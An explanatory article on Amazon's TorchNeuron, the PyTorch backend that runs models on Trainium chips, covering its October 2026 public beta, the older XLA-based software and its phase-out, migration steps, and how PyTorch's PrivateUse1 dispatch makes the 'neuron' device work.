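# TorchNeuron: how PyTorch code runs on Amazon's Trainium chips

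## What is TorchNeuron, and what did Amazon release in October 2026?

TorchNeuron is open-source software from Amazon that runs PyTorch programs on Trainium, a family of AI chips that Amazon designs and rents out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). PyTorch is the framework in which most AI developers write their models. It treats each kind of chip as a "device" with a short name, such as `cpu` for a computer's main processor or `cuda` for an Nvidia graphics chip. TorchNeuron adds a device named `neuron`, which a program selects to run on Trainium. Amazon announced TorchNeuron on 19 October 2026 and released it as a public beta. In its announcement, *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), the company says existing PyTorch code needs "a single configuration change and no rewrite".

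### What a PyTorch program does

PyTorch is a Python library whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A colour photograph, for example, can be a tensor of 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, with one grid each for red, green and blue. An operator is one basic computation on tensors, such as matrix multiplication or addition. A model is a long sequence of operators with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples.

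The training loop below slightly expands the first example in *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026), the launch post on the PyTorch project's blog.

```python
device = "neuron"        # "cuda" on an Nvidia GPU

model = MyModel().to(device)
loss_fn = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters())

for inputs, targets in dataloader:
    inputs, targets = inputs.to(device), targets.to(device)
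    optimizer.zero_grad()
    predictions = model(inputs)            # forward pass
    loss = loss_fn(predictions, targets)
    loss.backward()                        # backward pass
    optimizer.step()
```

Each turn of the loop takes one batch of examples. The call `model(inputs)` is the forward pass: the batch goes through the model's operators in order and comes out as predictions. `loss_fn` compares the predictions with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the predictions are. `loss.backward()` is the backward pass. It works back from the loss towards the inputs and computes a gradient for every parameter, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. `optimizer.step()` then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that should lower the loss. (`zero_grad()` clears the previous batch's gradients,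 because PyTorch otherwise adds the new ones to the old.)

Take a layer that multiplies a batch X by a matrix of parameters W, so that Y = XW, and write L for the loss. The forward pass does one matrix multiplication. In the backward pass the layer receives ∂L/∂Y from the layer after it and computes two products:

- ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), which the optimizer needs
- ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ, which goes on to the layer before

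The simplest update is then W ← W − η ∂L/∂W, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. AdamW, the optimizer in the loop, also uses running averages of earlier gradients. The programmer doesn't write any of this, because PyTorch records the operators that run in the forward pass and derives the backward ones from that record. A chip used for training therefore needs working code for the gradient operators and the optimizer's arithmetic, as well as for the model's own operators. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass.

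Simpson's version of the loop omits the line that moves the batches to the `neuron` device. Simpson moves only the model and labels that line the only change. However, an operator normally raises an error when its tensors are on different devices, and AWS's main documentation page for the software, *What is TorchNeuron?*, puts both the model and its input tensors on the `neuron` device. A program that already trains on an Nvidia chip also has to move its batches, so if it keeps the device name in one variable, as here, only the value of that variable changes.

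### Why these programs mostly run on Nvidia chips

Routines called kernels, rather than the loop itself, specify how to perform an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. PyTorch needs at least one kernel for each operator on each device. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations in parallel, the main source of kernels is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its own GPUs. CUDA includes a compiler, a runtime and large libraries of tuned kernels for common operators. Nellis (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language* that Nvidia has spent more than a decade on the software that makes PyTorch code run well on its chips.

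A rival chip can therefore have a high rated speed and still be a poor buy. If it lacks some operators or runs them slowly, the customer's engineers have to work around the gaps and then check that the altered model still learns what it did before. Google, which also designs AI chips, is trying to reduce this problem too. According to Nellis, it is working on better PyTorch tools to draw developers away from Nvidia.

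Amazon cannot reuse CUDA's kernels because they compile to instructions for Nvidia hardware, and Trainium chips have a different instruction set and arrangement of memory. Trainium needs its own compiler to turn tensor operations into machine code, and its own runtime, the software that loads compiled programs onto the chip, moves data in and out, and starts each computation.

### Trainium2 and Trainium3

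A Trainium chip's compute units are called NeuronCores. Each one has circuits for matrix multiplication and for simpler arithmetic, next to a small, very fast on-chip memory. Large tensors, such as a model's parameters, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much bigger but farther away. Data must move from HBM into on-chip memory before a NeuronCore can work on it, and the compiler plans most of these transfers.

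For Trainium2, AWS lists 96 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 2.9 TB per second, and a peak speed of 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Dividing the speed by the bandwidth gives about 230 operations for every byte read from or written to HBM. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle for part of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough. Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with n rows takes roughly n/3 operations per byte if each matrix crosses only once, so matrices with more than about 700 rows can keep the circuits busy. Adding two 16-bit tensors moves 6 bytes per addition (two numbers in, one out), which limits the chip to about half a trillion additions per second, less than a thousandth of its peak. Much of the speed a compiler can add to a model comes from avoiding such transfers.

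Trainium3 is the newer chip. AWS gives its figures for an UltraServer, a system that links up to 144 of the chips and has 20.7 TB of HBM and 706 TB per second of bandwidth. Each chip therefore has about 144 GB and 4.9 TB per second, roughly 50% more memory and 70% more bandwidth than Trainium2.

Customers rent the chips as cloud servers, which AWS calls instances. Trn2 instances contain Trainium2 chips and Trn3 instances contain Trainium3.

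The number of NeuronCores in a configuration file may be smaller than the number on the chip, because the compiler can join several physical NeuronCores into one wider "logical" core that pools their arithmetic circuits and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* describes groups of four, while AWS (2026) refers to groups of two on Trn3 in its release notes for the October software.

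### Eager mode and torch.compile

PyTorch can run the same model in two ways, and TorchNeuron supports both. The default is eager mode, in which PyTorch issues each operator as soon as the Python program reaches it. This lets a programmer print a tensor halfway through the model, stop at a breakpoint, or write an ordinary `if` statement that depends on a value the model has just computed. The drawback is that the chip receives many small jobs. For example, a layer that multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant to each column and sets negative values to zero runs as three operators, and the chip usually writes the intermediate results to HBM and reads them back between operators. AWS recommends eager mode for debugging, prototyping and inspecting intermediate values.

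The alternative is `torch.compile`, which captures many operators as a graph (a list of the operators and of which results feed into which) and passes the whole graph to a compiler. For the layer above, the compiler can produce one program that does the addition and the zeroing while the product is still in on-chip memory. Compilation takes time on the first call, but later calls reuse the result unless something relevant, such as the shape of the input, has changed. AWS therefore recommends this mode for production work and large models, where a program runs the same graph many times. Simpson explains that, besides the new device name, the program has to name the Neuron backend (a backend is the code that carries out PyTorch's operations on one kind of hardware), either in the call itself, as `torch.compile(model, backend="neuron")`, or once at the start through a default setting.

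### Where TorchNeuron sits in the Neuron SDK

TorchNeuron is part of the Neuron SDK (software development kit), which AWS describes as its developer stack for Trainium and for Inferentia, an older line of Amazon chips. When a developer's program calls PyTorch, PyTorch passes the operators meant for the `neuron` device to TorchNeuron. TorchNeuron translates them into a form that the Neuron Compiler accepts, and the compiler produces an executable file for the chip. The Neuron Runtime loads and runs that file with the help of the Neuron Driver, which lets the server's operating system control the hardware.

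The kit also includes tools outside this path. The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) is a Python-based language for writing Trainium kernels by hand, and Neuron Explorer shows where a program uses time and memory. There is also a separate plug-in for JAX, another framework for AI models. Only the PyTorch layer was new in October. Amazon updated the existing compiler, runtime and driver beneath it in the same release.

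### The October 2026 release

AWS says it first announced TorchNeuron in December 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference. Later that month, AWS (2025) listed it as a private beta in version 2.27.0 of the Neuron SDK. In October 2026, Amazon made the software and its source code available to everyone.

AWS announced the public beta of TorchNeuron on 19 October and planned the open-source release for the following day. It released Neuron 2.33.0 on 19 October and described TorchNeuron in the release notes as "now in public beta". Simpson wrote the same day that the beta would go live on GitHub on 20 October, to coincide with the opening of the PyTorch Conference North America in San Jose. *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium* (Cheng, 2026) also places the start of the public beta at the conference.

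TorchNeuron's licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. It runs only on Trn2 and Trn3 instances, a narrower range of hardware than the SDK supports. PyTorch programs run on first-generation Trainium and Inferentia2 through Amazon's earlier software, which builds on a compiler system called XLA. The release supports PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14. Its installable package is named `torch-neuronx`, the same name as the XLA-based software, so users can tell which of the two is installed by the version number.

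Although the software is in beta, AWS already recommends it for new work on PyTorch 2.14.

### What Amazon wants from it

Colin Brace, vice president of software at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs the chips, told Nellis that the aim was to reduce the number of steps developers must take to try them. "This has been about meeting customers where they're at," he said, adding that there were more than 30 early customers. Schultz argues that engineering time costs many companies, especially startups, more than chips do, so a cheaper chip saves them nothing if moving to it takes a team months. He adds that a company using one kind of hardware for both training and inference can switch idle inference capacity to training during quiet hours.

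Amazon also has a commercial motive. Nellis describes the release as an attempt to erode the advantage behind Nvidia's dominance, and Woollacott (2026), in *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*, sees the long-term goal as an easy alternative to the CUDA ecosystem. Amazon presents this goal as good for everyone. Schultz argues that if developers can move between chips without penalty, chipmakers have to compete for their business. The company also says it is contributing changes to PyTorch itself that remove chip-specific code, which would help other chipmakers too.

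Meta, where PyTorch began, endorsed the approach in the launch post, *Introducing TorchNeuron*. Jana van Greunen, Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, says there that "developers should have a consistent experience across hardware platforms" and that native support for Trainium expands their choice of hardware. She gives no measurements of how well TorchNeuron works.

The argument about choice is strongest for code like the loop above, which mentions the hardware in one place and is easy to move between Nvidia chips and Trainium in either direction. It is weaker for models that get their speed from hand-written kernels. A kernel written in CUDA for Nvidia GPUs or in NKI for Trainium does not run on the other chip, so a team that tunes heavily for either one brings back some of the porting work that TorchNeuron is meant to remove.

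## How did PyTorch run on Amazon's chips before, and what happens to that code?

TorchNeuron is the third package Amazon has written for running PyTorch on its own chips. The first, `torch-neuron`, came out in December 2019 and could only run models that were already trained. The second, `torch-neuronx`, came out in October 2022, could also train models, and relied on XLA. Code written for either package needs changes before it runs on TorchNeuron, and Amazon is phasing out support for the older software.

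### torch-neuron and ahead-of-time tracing

Amazon released `torch-neuron` alongside the original Inferentia chip, which it rents out in Inf1 instances. The user passed a finished model and an example input to the function `torch.neuron.trace`. It ran the example through the model, recorded the operators, and compiled them into a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format) file, the kind of program that Amazon's AI chips run. Users compiled the model before putting it into service, so compilation didn't delay requests.

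Tracing works well for a model that applies the same operators to every input. AWS lists image models such as ResNet and YOLO and text models such as BERT. However, a trace contains only the operations that ran on the example input, so if the model has an `if` statement that depends on a computed value, the compiled version applies the branch the example took to every later input. The package also could not train models.

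The second package also uses tracing. Its function `torch_neuronx.trace` prepares models for Inferentia2 in much the same way, and AWS compares it to PyTorch's `torch.jit.trace`.

### PyTorch/XLA and lazy execution

XLA, short for Accelerated Linear Algebra, compiles a graph of tensor operations for a particular chip. PyTorch/XLA is a separate project that connects PyTorch to XLA, and it is also used for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Amazon built `torch-neuronx` on top of PyTorch/XLA, so PyTorch programs referred to Trainium as a device named `xla`.

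XLA needs a whole graph, but a PyTorch program issues its operators one at a time. PyTorch/XLA gets around this with lazy execution: it records operators as they arrive and postpones the computation. For the `xla` device, the training loop shown earlier becomes:

```python
import torch_xla.core.xla_model as xm

device = xm.xla_device()                   # the "xla" device

model = MyModel().to(device)
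loss_fn = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters())

for inputs, targets in dataloader:
    inputs, targets = inputs.to(device), targets.to(device)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    predictions = model(inputs)            # recorded, not run
    loss = loss_fn(predictions, targets)   # recorded, not run
    loss.backward()                        # recorded, not run
    optimizer.step()                       # recorded, not run
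    xm.mark_step()                         # compile and run
```

One turn of this loop goes as follows:

1. When Python reaches `model(inputs)`, PyTorch/XLA adds each operator to a graph. It hands back placeholder tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no values.
2. `loss.backward()` and `optimizer.step()` add the gradient operators and the parameter updates to the same graph.
3. `xm.mark_step()` closes the graph. The Neuron Compiler turns it into a program, the chip runs the program, and the placeholders receive their values.
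4. For the next batch, Python records the graph again. If it matches a graph from before, the chip reuses the existing program. If it differs, the compiler has to produce a new one.

A graph also ends wherever the program needs an actual number, for example at `print(loss)` or `loss.item()`. Suppose a programmer prints the loss on every hundredth batch, right after computing it. On those batches, PyTorch/XLA has to compile and run two graphs instead of one, which adds compile time. The first ends at the loss and the second covers the rest of the step. The other ninety-nine batches use the original graph.

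AWS's *Developer Guide for Training with PyTorch NeuronX* recommends one compilation and one execution per training iteration. To print a loss without going against this advice, the programmer wraps the print in `xm.add_step_closure()`, which delays it until the step has run. An `if` statement that sends batches along different paths also produces extra graphs, as does a batch of an unusual size. In April 2024, AWS added automatic bucketing, which compiles a model for a few fixed input sizes and pads each input up to the nearest one (AWS, 2024).

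Lazy execution also had an advantage. The compiler received the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update as one graph, so it could look for optimizations across all three without the programmer requesting them.

### What made porting and debugging hard

The loop above differs from the original only in the import, the device and the step marker. PyTorch's documentation uses a nearly identical loop to show how easily a model moves to XLA. AWS promised in its launch post for the first Trainium instances that users could train "with only a few changes to your training code". That was fair for a simple script on one NeuronCore. Amazon now makes a similar promise for TorchNeuron, so a buyer can learn little from a short example loop about how hard a real port will be.

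Debugging was difficult. At a breakpoint halfway through a model, the tensors had no values yet, and inspecting one triggered a compilation. Errors that occur only when the chip runs the program, such as running out of memory, were reported at the step marker, possibly hundreds of operators after the line that caused them.

The compiler also reduced numerical precision. By default, it converted 32-bit matrix multiplications to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, so a model could give slightly different results on Trainium with no visible cause in its code. AWS left this conversion on by default until December 2025. Users who preferred PyTorch's own method for mixing number formats had to switch it off. On a machine without an Nvidia GPU, AWS's example then replaces a PyTorch function that checks for bfloat16 support on Nvidia GPUs with one that always returns "true".

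Some bugs produced wrong numbers without an error message. The April to June 2025 entries in AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* list a bug that returned the wrong data when a program split a two-dimensional tensor along its second dimension. AWS (2025) still listed it in December. With PyTorch 2.5, certain sequences of operations around `xm.save()` could corrupt other tensors unless the program called `xm.mark_step()` first. AWS traced several of these problems to PyTorch/XLA. When PyTorch/XLA 2.6 made the initial training of BERT about 10% slower, AWS's workaround was for users to build a patched version from source.

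Function names changed as well. PyTorch/XLA 2.7 removed `xm.xrt_world_size()` and `xm.get_ordinal()`, which a script calls to find out how many workers there are and which one it is. Version 2.8 deprecated `xm.mark_step()` in favour of `torch_xla.sync()`. AWS's developer guide still recommends the two removed functions, and anyone who follows it on PyTorch 2.9 gets an error.

Library developers also had to write special code for Amazon's chips. For example, MosaicML's training library, Composer, has a separate class for them that imports PyTorch/XLA, turns off the compiler's number conversion and selects XLA for communication between workers (*Source code for composer.devices.device_neuron*, 2024). TorchNeuron should make most code of this kind unnecessary, since it follows PyTorch's ordinary rules for devices.

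### The missing features and the NxD libraries

Large models need many chips, and here the older software was furthest from standard PyTorch. Throughout 2025, AWS listed the same unsupported features for `torch-neuronx`:

- `torch.compile`
- Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which gives every worker a full copy of the model and a share of each batch, then averages the gradients
- Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which also divides the parameters, gradients and optimizer data among the workers
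- GSPMD, an XLA feature that lets a programmer mark how to split a few tensors and leaves the compiler to work out the rest

DDP and FSDP are the usual ways to train on several GPUs. PyTorch documents how to use DDP with PyTorch/XLA, so the missing DDP support was specific to Amazon's version. Following Amazon's developer guide, users instead remove the DDP wrapper, replace the data loader with `MpDeviceLoader`, and replace `optimizer.step()` with `xm.optimizer_step(optimizer)`, which combines the workers' gradients before updating the parameters.

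This method still needs a full copy of the model on every worker, so it can't be used for the largest models. For these, Amazon wrote its own libraries, called NeuronX Distributed (NxD). NxD Core supplied the building blocks for dividing a model. NxD Training added ready-made training set-ups that users could control with configuration files or PyTorch Lightning, a popular library that manages training loops. By April 2024, the software could divide a model's layers automatically among groups of chips and save progress while training continued.

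NxD Inference came out in December 2024, together with support for Trainium2. AWS (2024) presented it as a simpler way to deploy large models, and connected it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. It could run Llama 3.1 405B, among other models. At two bytes each, the model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB, so holding them in memory requires at least nine Trainium2 chips.

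The libraries filled a gap, but they tied users to Amazon's interfaces, which didn't last. Before NxD Inference, Amazon offered a library called Transformers NeuronX. It was still adding features to that library in April 2024, but ended support with Neuron 2.26 in 2025 and directed users to NxD Inference. In May 2025, AWS took NxD Inference out of beta and recommended it for all inference on more than one chip (AWS, 2025). A year later, AWS put it into maintenance mode, with only critical fixes. AWS now directs users to a plug-in called vLLM Neuron, which is the third inference library for a team that has followed its advice since early 2024.

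### The switch to TorchNeuron

On 16 December 2025, AWS (2025) announced that PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version to use XLA and that TorchNeuron would replace it starting with PyTorch 2.10. AWS expected to make the change in the next release of the Neuron SDK, but made it in the fifth, counting the planned release as the first.

| Neuron release | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27.0 | 19 December 2025 | PyTorch 2.9 arrives on XLA. TorchNeuron is in private beta, with the switch planned for Neuron 2.28 and PyTorch 2.10. |
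| 2.28.0 | 26 February 2026 | AWS moves the switch to an unspecified future release. |
| 2.30.0 | 21 May 2026 | Support for training with PyTorch/XLA ends. The new plan for the switch is Neuron 2.31 and PyTorch 2.12. |
| 2.31.0 | 7 July 2026 | The release comes out without a public TorchNeuron. |
| 2.33.0 | 19 October 2026 | TorchNeuron enters public beta on PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14. |

Amazon's public releases therefore jump from PyTorch 2.9 to 2.13. Versions of `torch-neuronx` up to 2.9 probably use XLA, and 2.13 and later are probably TorchNeuron. AWS's overview of TorchNeuron describes all versions before 2.14 as XLA-based, but its release notes are more specific and list version 2.13.3.0 as TorchNeuron.

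Because of the delay, the current Neuron release offered the general public no supported way to train a PyTorch model on Trainium for five months, from May to October. In *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30* (2026), AWS told customers to move to TorchNeuron, which was still in private beta and available only by asking an account manager. AWS advised existing users of the NxD training libraries to stay on Neuron 2.28 and PyTorch 2.9 until they were ready to move. That kept their programs running, but on software two releases old.

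### What each chip's users can still run

On Trn2 and Trn3 instances, Neuron 2.33 is the last release that supports the remaining parts of the older software. Neuron 2.34 ends support there for inference through PyTorch/XLA, NxD Inference, and the NxD Core functions that prepare models for inference. It also ends support there for the XLA option in vLLM Neuron, which already uses TorchNeuron's route by default.

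AWS hasn't given a date for Neuron 2.34. The 2026 releases came six to nine weeks apart, and at that pace 2.34 would arrive between 30 November and 21 December. AWS's release history, whose newest entry is from 12 November, lists no Neuron 2.33.1 and no change to the end of support. AWS has moved such deadlines before (it first planned to end XLA training support when PyTorch 2.10 arrived), but a team that relies on the older inference software can't count on another delay.

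Users of first-generation Trainium are worse off. TorchNeuron doesn't run on Trn1 instances, and the notice that ended XLA training support covers all Trainium chips. These users can keep training with an older Neuron release, but to train with a supported one, they have to rent Trn2 or Trn3 instances.

Trn1 and Inferentia2 users can stay on PyTorch/XLA for inference. AWS's *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances* (2026) limits this support to PyTorch 2.9 and to critical bug and security fixes, and sets no end date. The NxD Inference library dropped support for both chips in Neuron 2.29, so users who need it on these chips have to stay on Neuron 2.28.

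The original Inferentia is further behind. AWS directs Inf1 users to its ready-made machine images from Neuron 2.26.1 or earlier. The last driver that works with the chip is version 2.24, for which AWS still promises security patches. *Get Started with PyTorch Neuron on Inf1 (Archived)* has a warning that AWS no longer maintains it.

### What a migrating user has to rewrite

Converting a script that uses PyTorch/XLA directly mostly involves deleting special calls and restoring the standard PyTorch ones. Converting code built on the NxD libraries takes more work, because those libraries determine how the model is divided among chips.

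| Older code | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `xla` device and `torch_xla` imports | `neuron` device; PyTorch loads TorchNeuron automatically |
| `xm.mark_step()` or `torch_xla.sync()` | Nothing; delete the call |
| `MpDeviceLoader` | An ordinary data loader, with each batch moved to `neuron` |
| `xm.optimizer_step(optimizer)` | `optimizer.step()`, with DDP or FSDP to combine gradients |
| `xm.save()` | `torch.save()` |
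| `torch.autocast` with device type `xla` | The same call with device type `neuron` |
| NxD training code | DDP, FSDP or DTensor, or the TorchTitan library |
| NxD Core code that builds or traces a model for inference | `torch.compile` with TorchNeuron |
| NxD Inference | vLLM Neuron |

DTensor is PyTorch's own type for a tensor split across several devices, and TorchTitan is a PyTorch library for training large models. AWS's *NxD Inference and NxD Core maintenance support with Neuron SDK 2.31* points to a guide for moving from NxD Inference to vLLM Neuron. AWS has archived its NxD Training tutorials and warns in *NxD Training (archived)* that they may not run on current releases.

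If a user only removes the XLA calls from a script, it will run in eager mode, where TorchNeuron compiles each operator separately. The old script compiled a whole training step at once, so the new one may run more slowly until the user adds `torch.compile`. A fair speed comparison between the two packages has to include that change.

Some saved models also need converting. Files saved with `torch_xla.utils.serialization.save`, PyTorch/XLA's memory-saving alternative to `xm.save()`, can be read only by the matching load function. A user with such files should load them in the old environment and save them again with `torch.save()` before moving. A team that wants to check the new results against the old ones should keep the old environment for a while, because the two packages share a name and can't be installed in the same Python environment.

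## What does the single configuration change set in motion?

The line `model.to("neuron")` copies a model's parameters to the Trainium chip and marks each one as a `neuron` tensor. It doesn't translate or compile anything. PyTorch chooses the code for each operator by the device of the operator's inputs, so once the parameters and the batch are on `neuron`, PyTorch sends their operators to TorchNeuron. The results are also `neuron` tensors, so the loss, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages end up on the chip without further code changes.

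### How PyTorch finds TorchNeuron

The `neuron` device comes from TorchNeuron, an "out-of-tree" backend whose code is outside PyTorch's own repository. Programs used to import such backends by hand, but since version 2.5 PyTorch can load them automatically.

PyTorch's *Autoload Mechanism* (2025) explains that this relies on entry points, a standard way for one Python package to find functions in another. A backend package lists a start-up function under the heading `torch.backends` in its installation script. For a package called `torch_foo`, the entry looks like this:

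```python
entry_points={
    "torch.backends": [
        "torch_foo = torch_foo:_autoload",
    ],
}
```

When a program runs `import torch`, PyTorch searches the installed packages for this heading, imports the ones it finds and calls their start-up functions. The backend registers itself during that import. According to AWS, a program therefore needs `import torch_neuronx` only to use Amazon's own functions, such as the one that registers an NKI kernel as a PyTorch operator.

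The drawback is that a broken backend package can stop `import torch` from working, even in a program that only uses the CPU. The error message begins "Failed to load the backend extension". PyTorch's *Autoloading Out-of-Tree Extension* advises users to switch autoloading off and contact the package's maintainer. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0 switches autoloading off.

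All of this assumes the software is already installed. AWS's *Install PyTorch via manual installation* estimates that it takes 15 minutes to install the Neuron driver, runtime and compiler, the CPU build of PyTorch, and `torch-neuronx`. The `torch-neuronx` package has to come from Amazon's own package repository. The version on PyPI, Python's default package index, is an empty placeholder with installation instructions, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026).

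### The PrivateUse1 slot

PyTorch identifies each kind of device by a dispatch key, such as `CPU` or `CUDA`. It stores a tensor's keys in a single 64-bit number, which limits how many keys can exist. Chipmakers used to test a new backend with one of three reserved keys and then apply for a key of their own. As more of them applied, this became impractical because each new key required edits to many PyTorch files and used some of the remaining space. PyTorch's *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* says the community therefore began to recommend that new backends permanently use one of the reserved keys, `PrivateUse1`. PyTorch 2.1 added most of the support this required.

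A backend takes the slot in two steps. It registers its code under `PrivateUse1`, and then it gives the slot a friendlier name:

```python
torch.utils.rename_privateuse1_backend("neuron")
```

Users can now write `"neuron"` wherever PyTorch expects a device name, though PyTorch still uses `PrivateUse1` internally. A process can rename the `PrivateUse1` slot only once, and trying to change the name again causes an error, according to PyTorch's *torch.utils.backend_registration.rename_privateuse1_backend*. One program therefore can't use Trainium together with another chip that relies on the slot, such as Huawei's Ascend. PyTorch Paris' *TorchTPU* (2026) reports that Google has also chosen the slot for TPUs. The restriction rarely matters, since few servers contain two such chips.

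The slot comes with scaffolding, but the chipmaker has to supply the parts that touch the hardware. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* and the PrivateUse1 tutorial describe these main parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Memory allocator | Reserves and frees space on the chip for tensors |
| Streams and events | A stream is a queue of work that the chip runs in order. An event marks a point in the queue that other work can wait for. |
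| Device guard | Switches to a particular device for a few operations, then switches back |
| Hooks | Functions that PyTorch calls to count the devices or find the current one |
| Generator | Keeps the state of the random-number sequence, which PyTorch uses to initialize parameters, for example |
| Operators | Perform each ATen operator on the chip (ATen is PyTorch's core set) |
| Gradient code | Replaces PyTorch's standard gradient rules where they don't suit the chip |
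| Autocast rules | Set which operators switch to a 16-bit format when the user turns on mixed precision |
| Saving and loading | Stores any extra information that the backend attaches to its tensors |

The call `torch.manual_seed(0)` can set the seed (the number that starts a random sequence) on every device, but each backend has its own random number generator, so the same seed may produce different starting parameters on Trainium and on an Nvidia GPU. To compare training on the two chips, it's safer to create the parameters on the CPU and then move them, as `MyModel().to("neuron")` does.

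### From `model.to("neuron")` to Trainium code

Suppose a model has one layer, whose parameter matrix W holds 1024 × 4096 32-bit numbers. `model.to("neuron")` then does the following:

1. PyTorch converts the name `"neuron"` into a device, which consists of the type `PrivateUse1` and the number of a particular device.
2. It goes through the model's parameters and buffers. (Buffers are tensors that belong to the model but that the optimizer doesn't adjust, such as running averages.)
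3. For each tensor, TorchNeuron reserves memory on the chip, about 16.8 MB for W, and copies the values there from the server's main memory.
4. The model now refers to the tensors on the chip instead of the originals.

The Neuron Runtime may also start at this point. PyTorch's *torch.accelerator* (2024) explains that accelerator runtimes start only when an operation first uses the device. PyTorch programs often load data in worker processes, which they may create by copying the main process, and a runtime that is already active can break in the copies.

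The layer then runs its forward pass on the batch X, which has 64 rows of 1024 numbers and is also on the `neuron` device. It computes `Y = torch.mm(X, W)`, where `mm` is the ATen operator for multiplying two matrices.

The dispatcher now has to find the right code for `mm`. It works like a table with a row for every operator and a column for every dispatch key. A backend fills in its own column. In PyTorch's C++ interface, the entry for `mm` could look like this, with `neuron_mm` standing in for the backend's function:

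```cpp
TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(aten, PrivateUse1, m) {
  m.impl("mm", TORCH_FN(neuron_mm));
}
```

The call goes through the table twice:

1. The dispatcher combines the keys of X and W. Two of them matter here: `AutogradPrivateUse1`, for gradients, and `PrivateUse1`, for the computation itself. The gradient key has priority.
2. Under the gradient key, the dispatcher finds PyTorch's standard gradient code for `mm`. That code records that `mm` produced Y and keeps the inputs that the backward pass will need. It then calls `mm` again with the gradient key switched off.
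3. This time the dispatcher reaches the `PrivateUse1` column and calls TorchNeuron's code for `mm`, which compiles the operation if necessary and queues it on the chip. Y comes back as a `neuron` tensor.

Mixed precision adds a first step, under the key `AutocastPrivateUse1`, in which PyTorch converts X and W to a 16-bit format.

When the program calls `loss.backward()`, PyTorch works back through the records from step 2. For Y, it applies the gradient rule for matrix products to compute Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y) and (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ. Both are matrix multiplications on `neuron` tensors, so PyTorch calls `mm` for each, and the dispatcher again sends the call to TorchNeuron's code. Amazon needs only one implementation of `mm` for all three products and doesn't have to write a gradient rule for it.

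Each of these products takes about 268 million multiplications, so the backward pass through such a layer takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. The model's first layer is an exception because its X is the batch itself. Training doesn't adjust the batch, so PyTorch skips the second product.

Some gradients need a separate entry in the table. Layer normalization, for example, has its own backward operator, `native_layer_norm_backward`. If the backend's column has no entry for an operator, PyTorch raises an error by default. A backend can register a CPU fallback instead, as TorchNeuron does in eager mode.

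### What "unmodified" covers

Amazon's descriptions of the change differ. It promises "no rewrite needed" in the headline of Schultz's announcement and "virtually no changes" in the line below. AWS goes further on its product page, where it describes "running native PyTorch code unchanged on Trainium". It is more careful in its technical documentation, where it says that a model in "standard PyTorch" runs once the user sets the device to `neuron`, and that code written against `torch.accelerator` "needs no change".

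How much a program needs to change depends on how it refers to the hardware, and only programs that never name a chip can run unchanged.

PyTorch's developers created `torch.accelerator` for programs of that kind. As Yu (2025), in *torch.accelerator*, explains, PyTorch's operators were already the same for every device, but the functions for managing a device were not. Nvidia GPUs had `torch.cuda`, Intel GPUs had `torch.xpu`, and a portable program had to handle each separately. `torch.accelerator` offers one set of functions and forwards each call to the active backend. The PyTorch beginner's tutorial now selects its device this way:

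```python
# before and after: no edit
device = (torch.accelerator.current_accelerator().type
          if torch.accelerator.is_available() else "cpu")
model = MyModel().to(device)
```

On a Trainium server, `device` becomes `"neuron"`. However, selecting the device with `torch.accelerator` doesn't guarantee that the rest of the program is portable. The example in PyTorch's *torch.accelerator.current_accelerator* selects the device the same way, then checks for 16-bit support with separate branches for `cuda`, `xpu` and `cpu`. On Trainium, none of these branches applies, so the variable for the result is never set and the program crashes when it uses that variable.

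Many older programs name the device themselves, and here the name has to change:

```python
# before
device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16):
    predictions = model(inputs)

# after
device = "neuron"
with torch.autocast("neuron", dtype=torch.bfloat16):
    predictions = model(inputs)
```

The first line of the old version is very common and easy to miss when porting. On a Trainium server, `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns false, so the program runs on the CPU without an error, but far more slowly. Printing `next(model.parameters()).device` shows which device the model is on.

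Intel's GPU Migration Toolkit offers another way around hard-coded device names. It automatically changes `device="cuda"` to `hpu`, the device name for Intel's Gaudi AI chips. This saves the user some editing, but the source code then doesn't show which chip the program uses.

Code that calls `torch.compile` also has to specify the Neuron backend, even if it selects its device through `torch.accelerator`. Otherwise `torch.compile` defaults to the TorchInductor compiler, which TorchNeuron does not use.

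```python
# before
model = torch.compile(model)

# after: name the backend once, before any compilation
torch.compiler.set_default_backend("neuron")
model = torch.compile(model, dynamic=False)

# or name it in each call
model = torch.compile(model, backend="neuron", dynamic=False)
```

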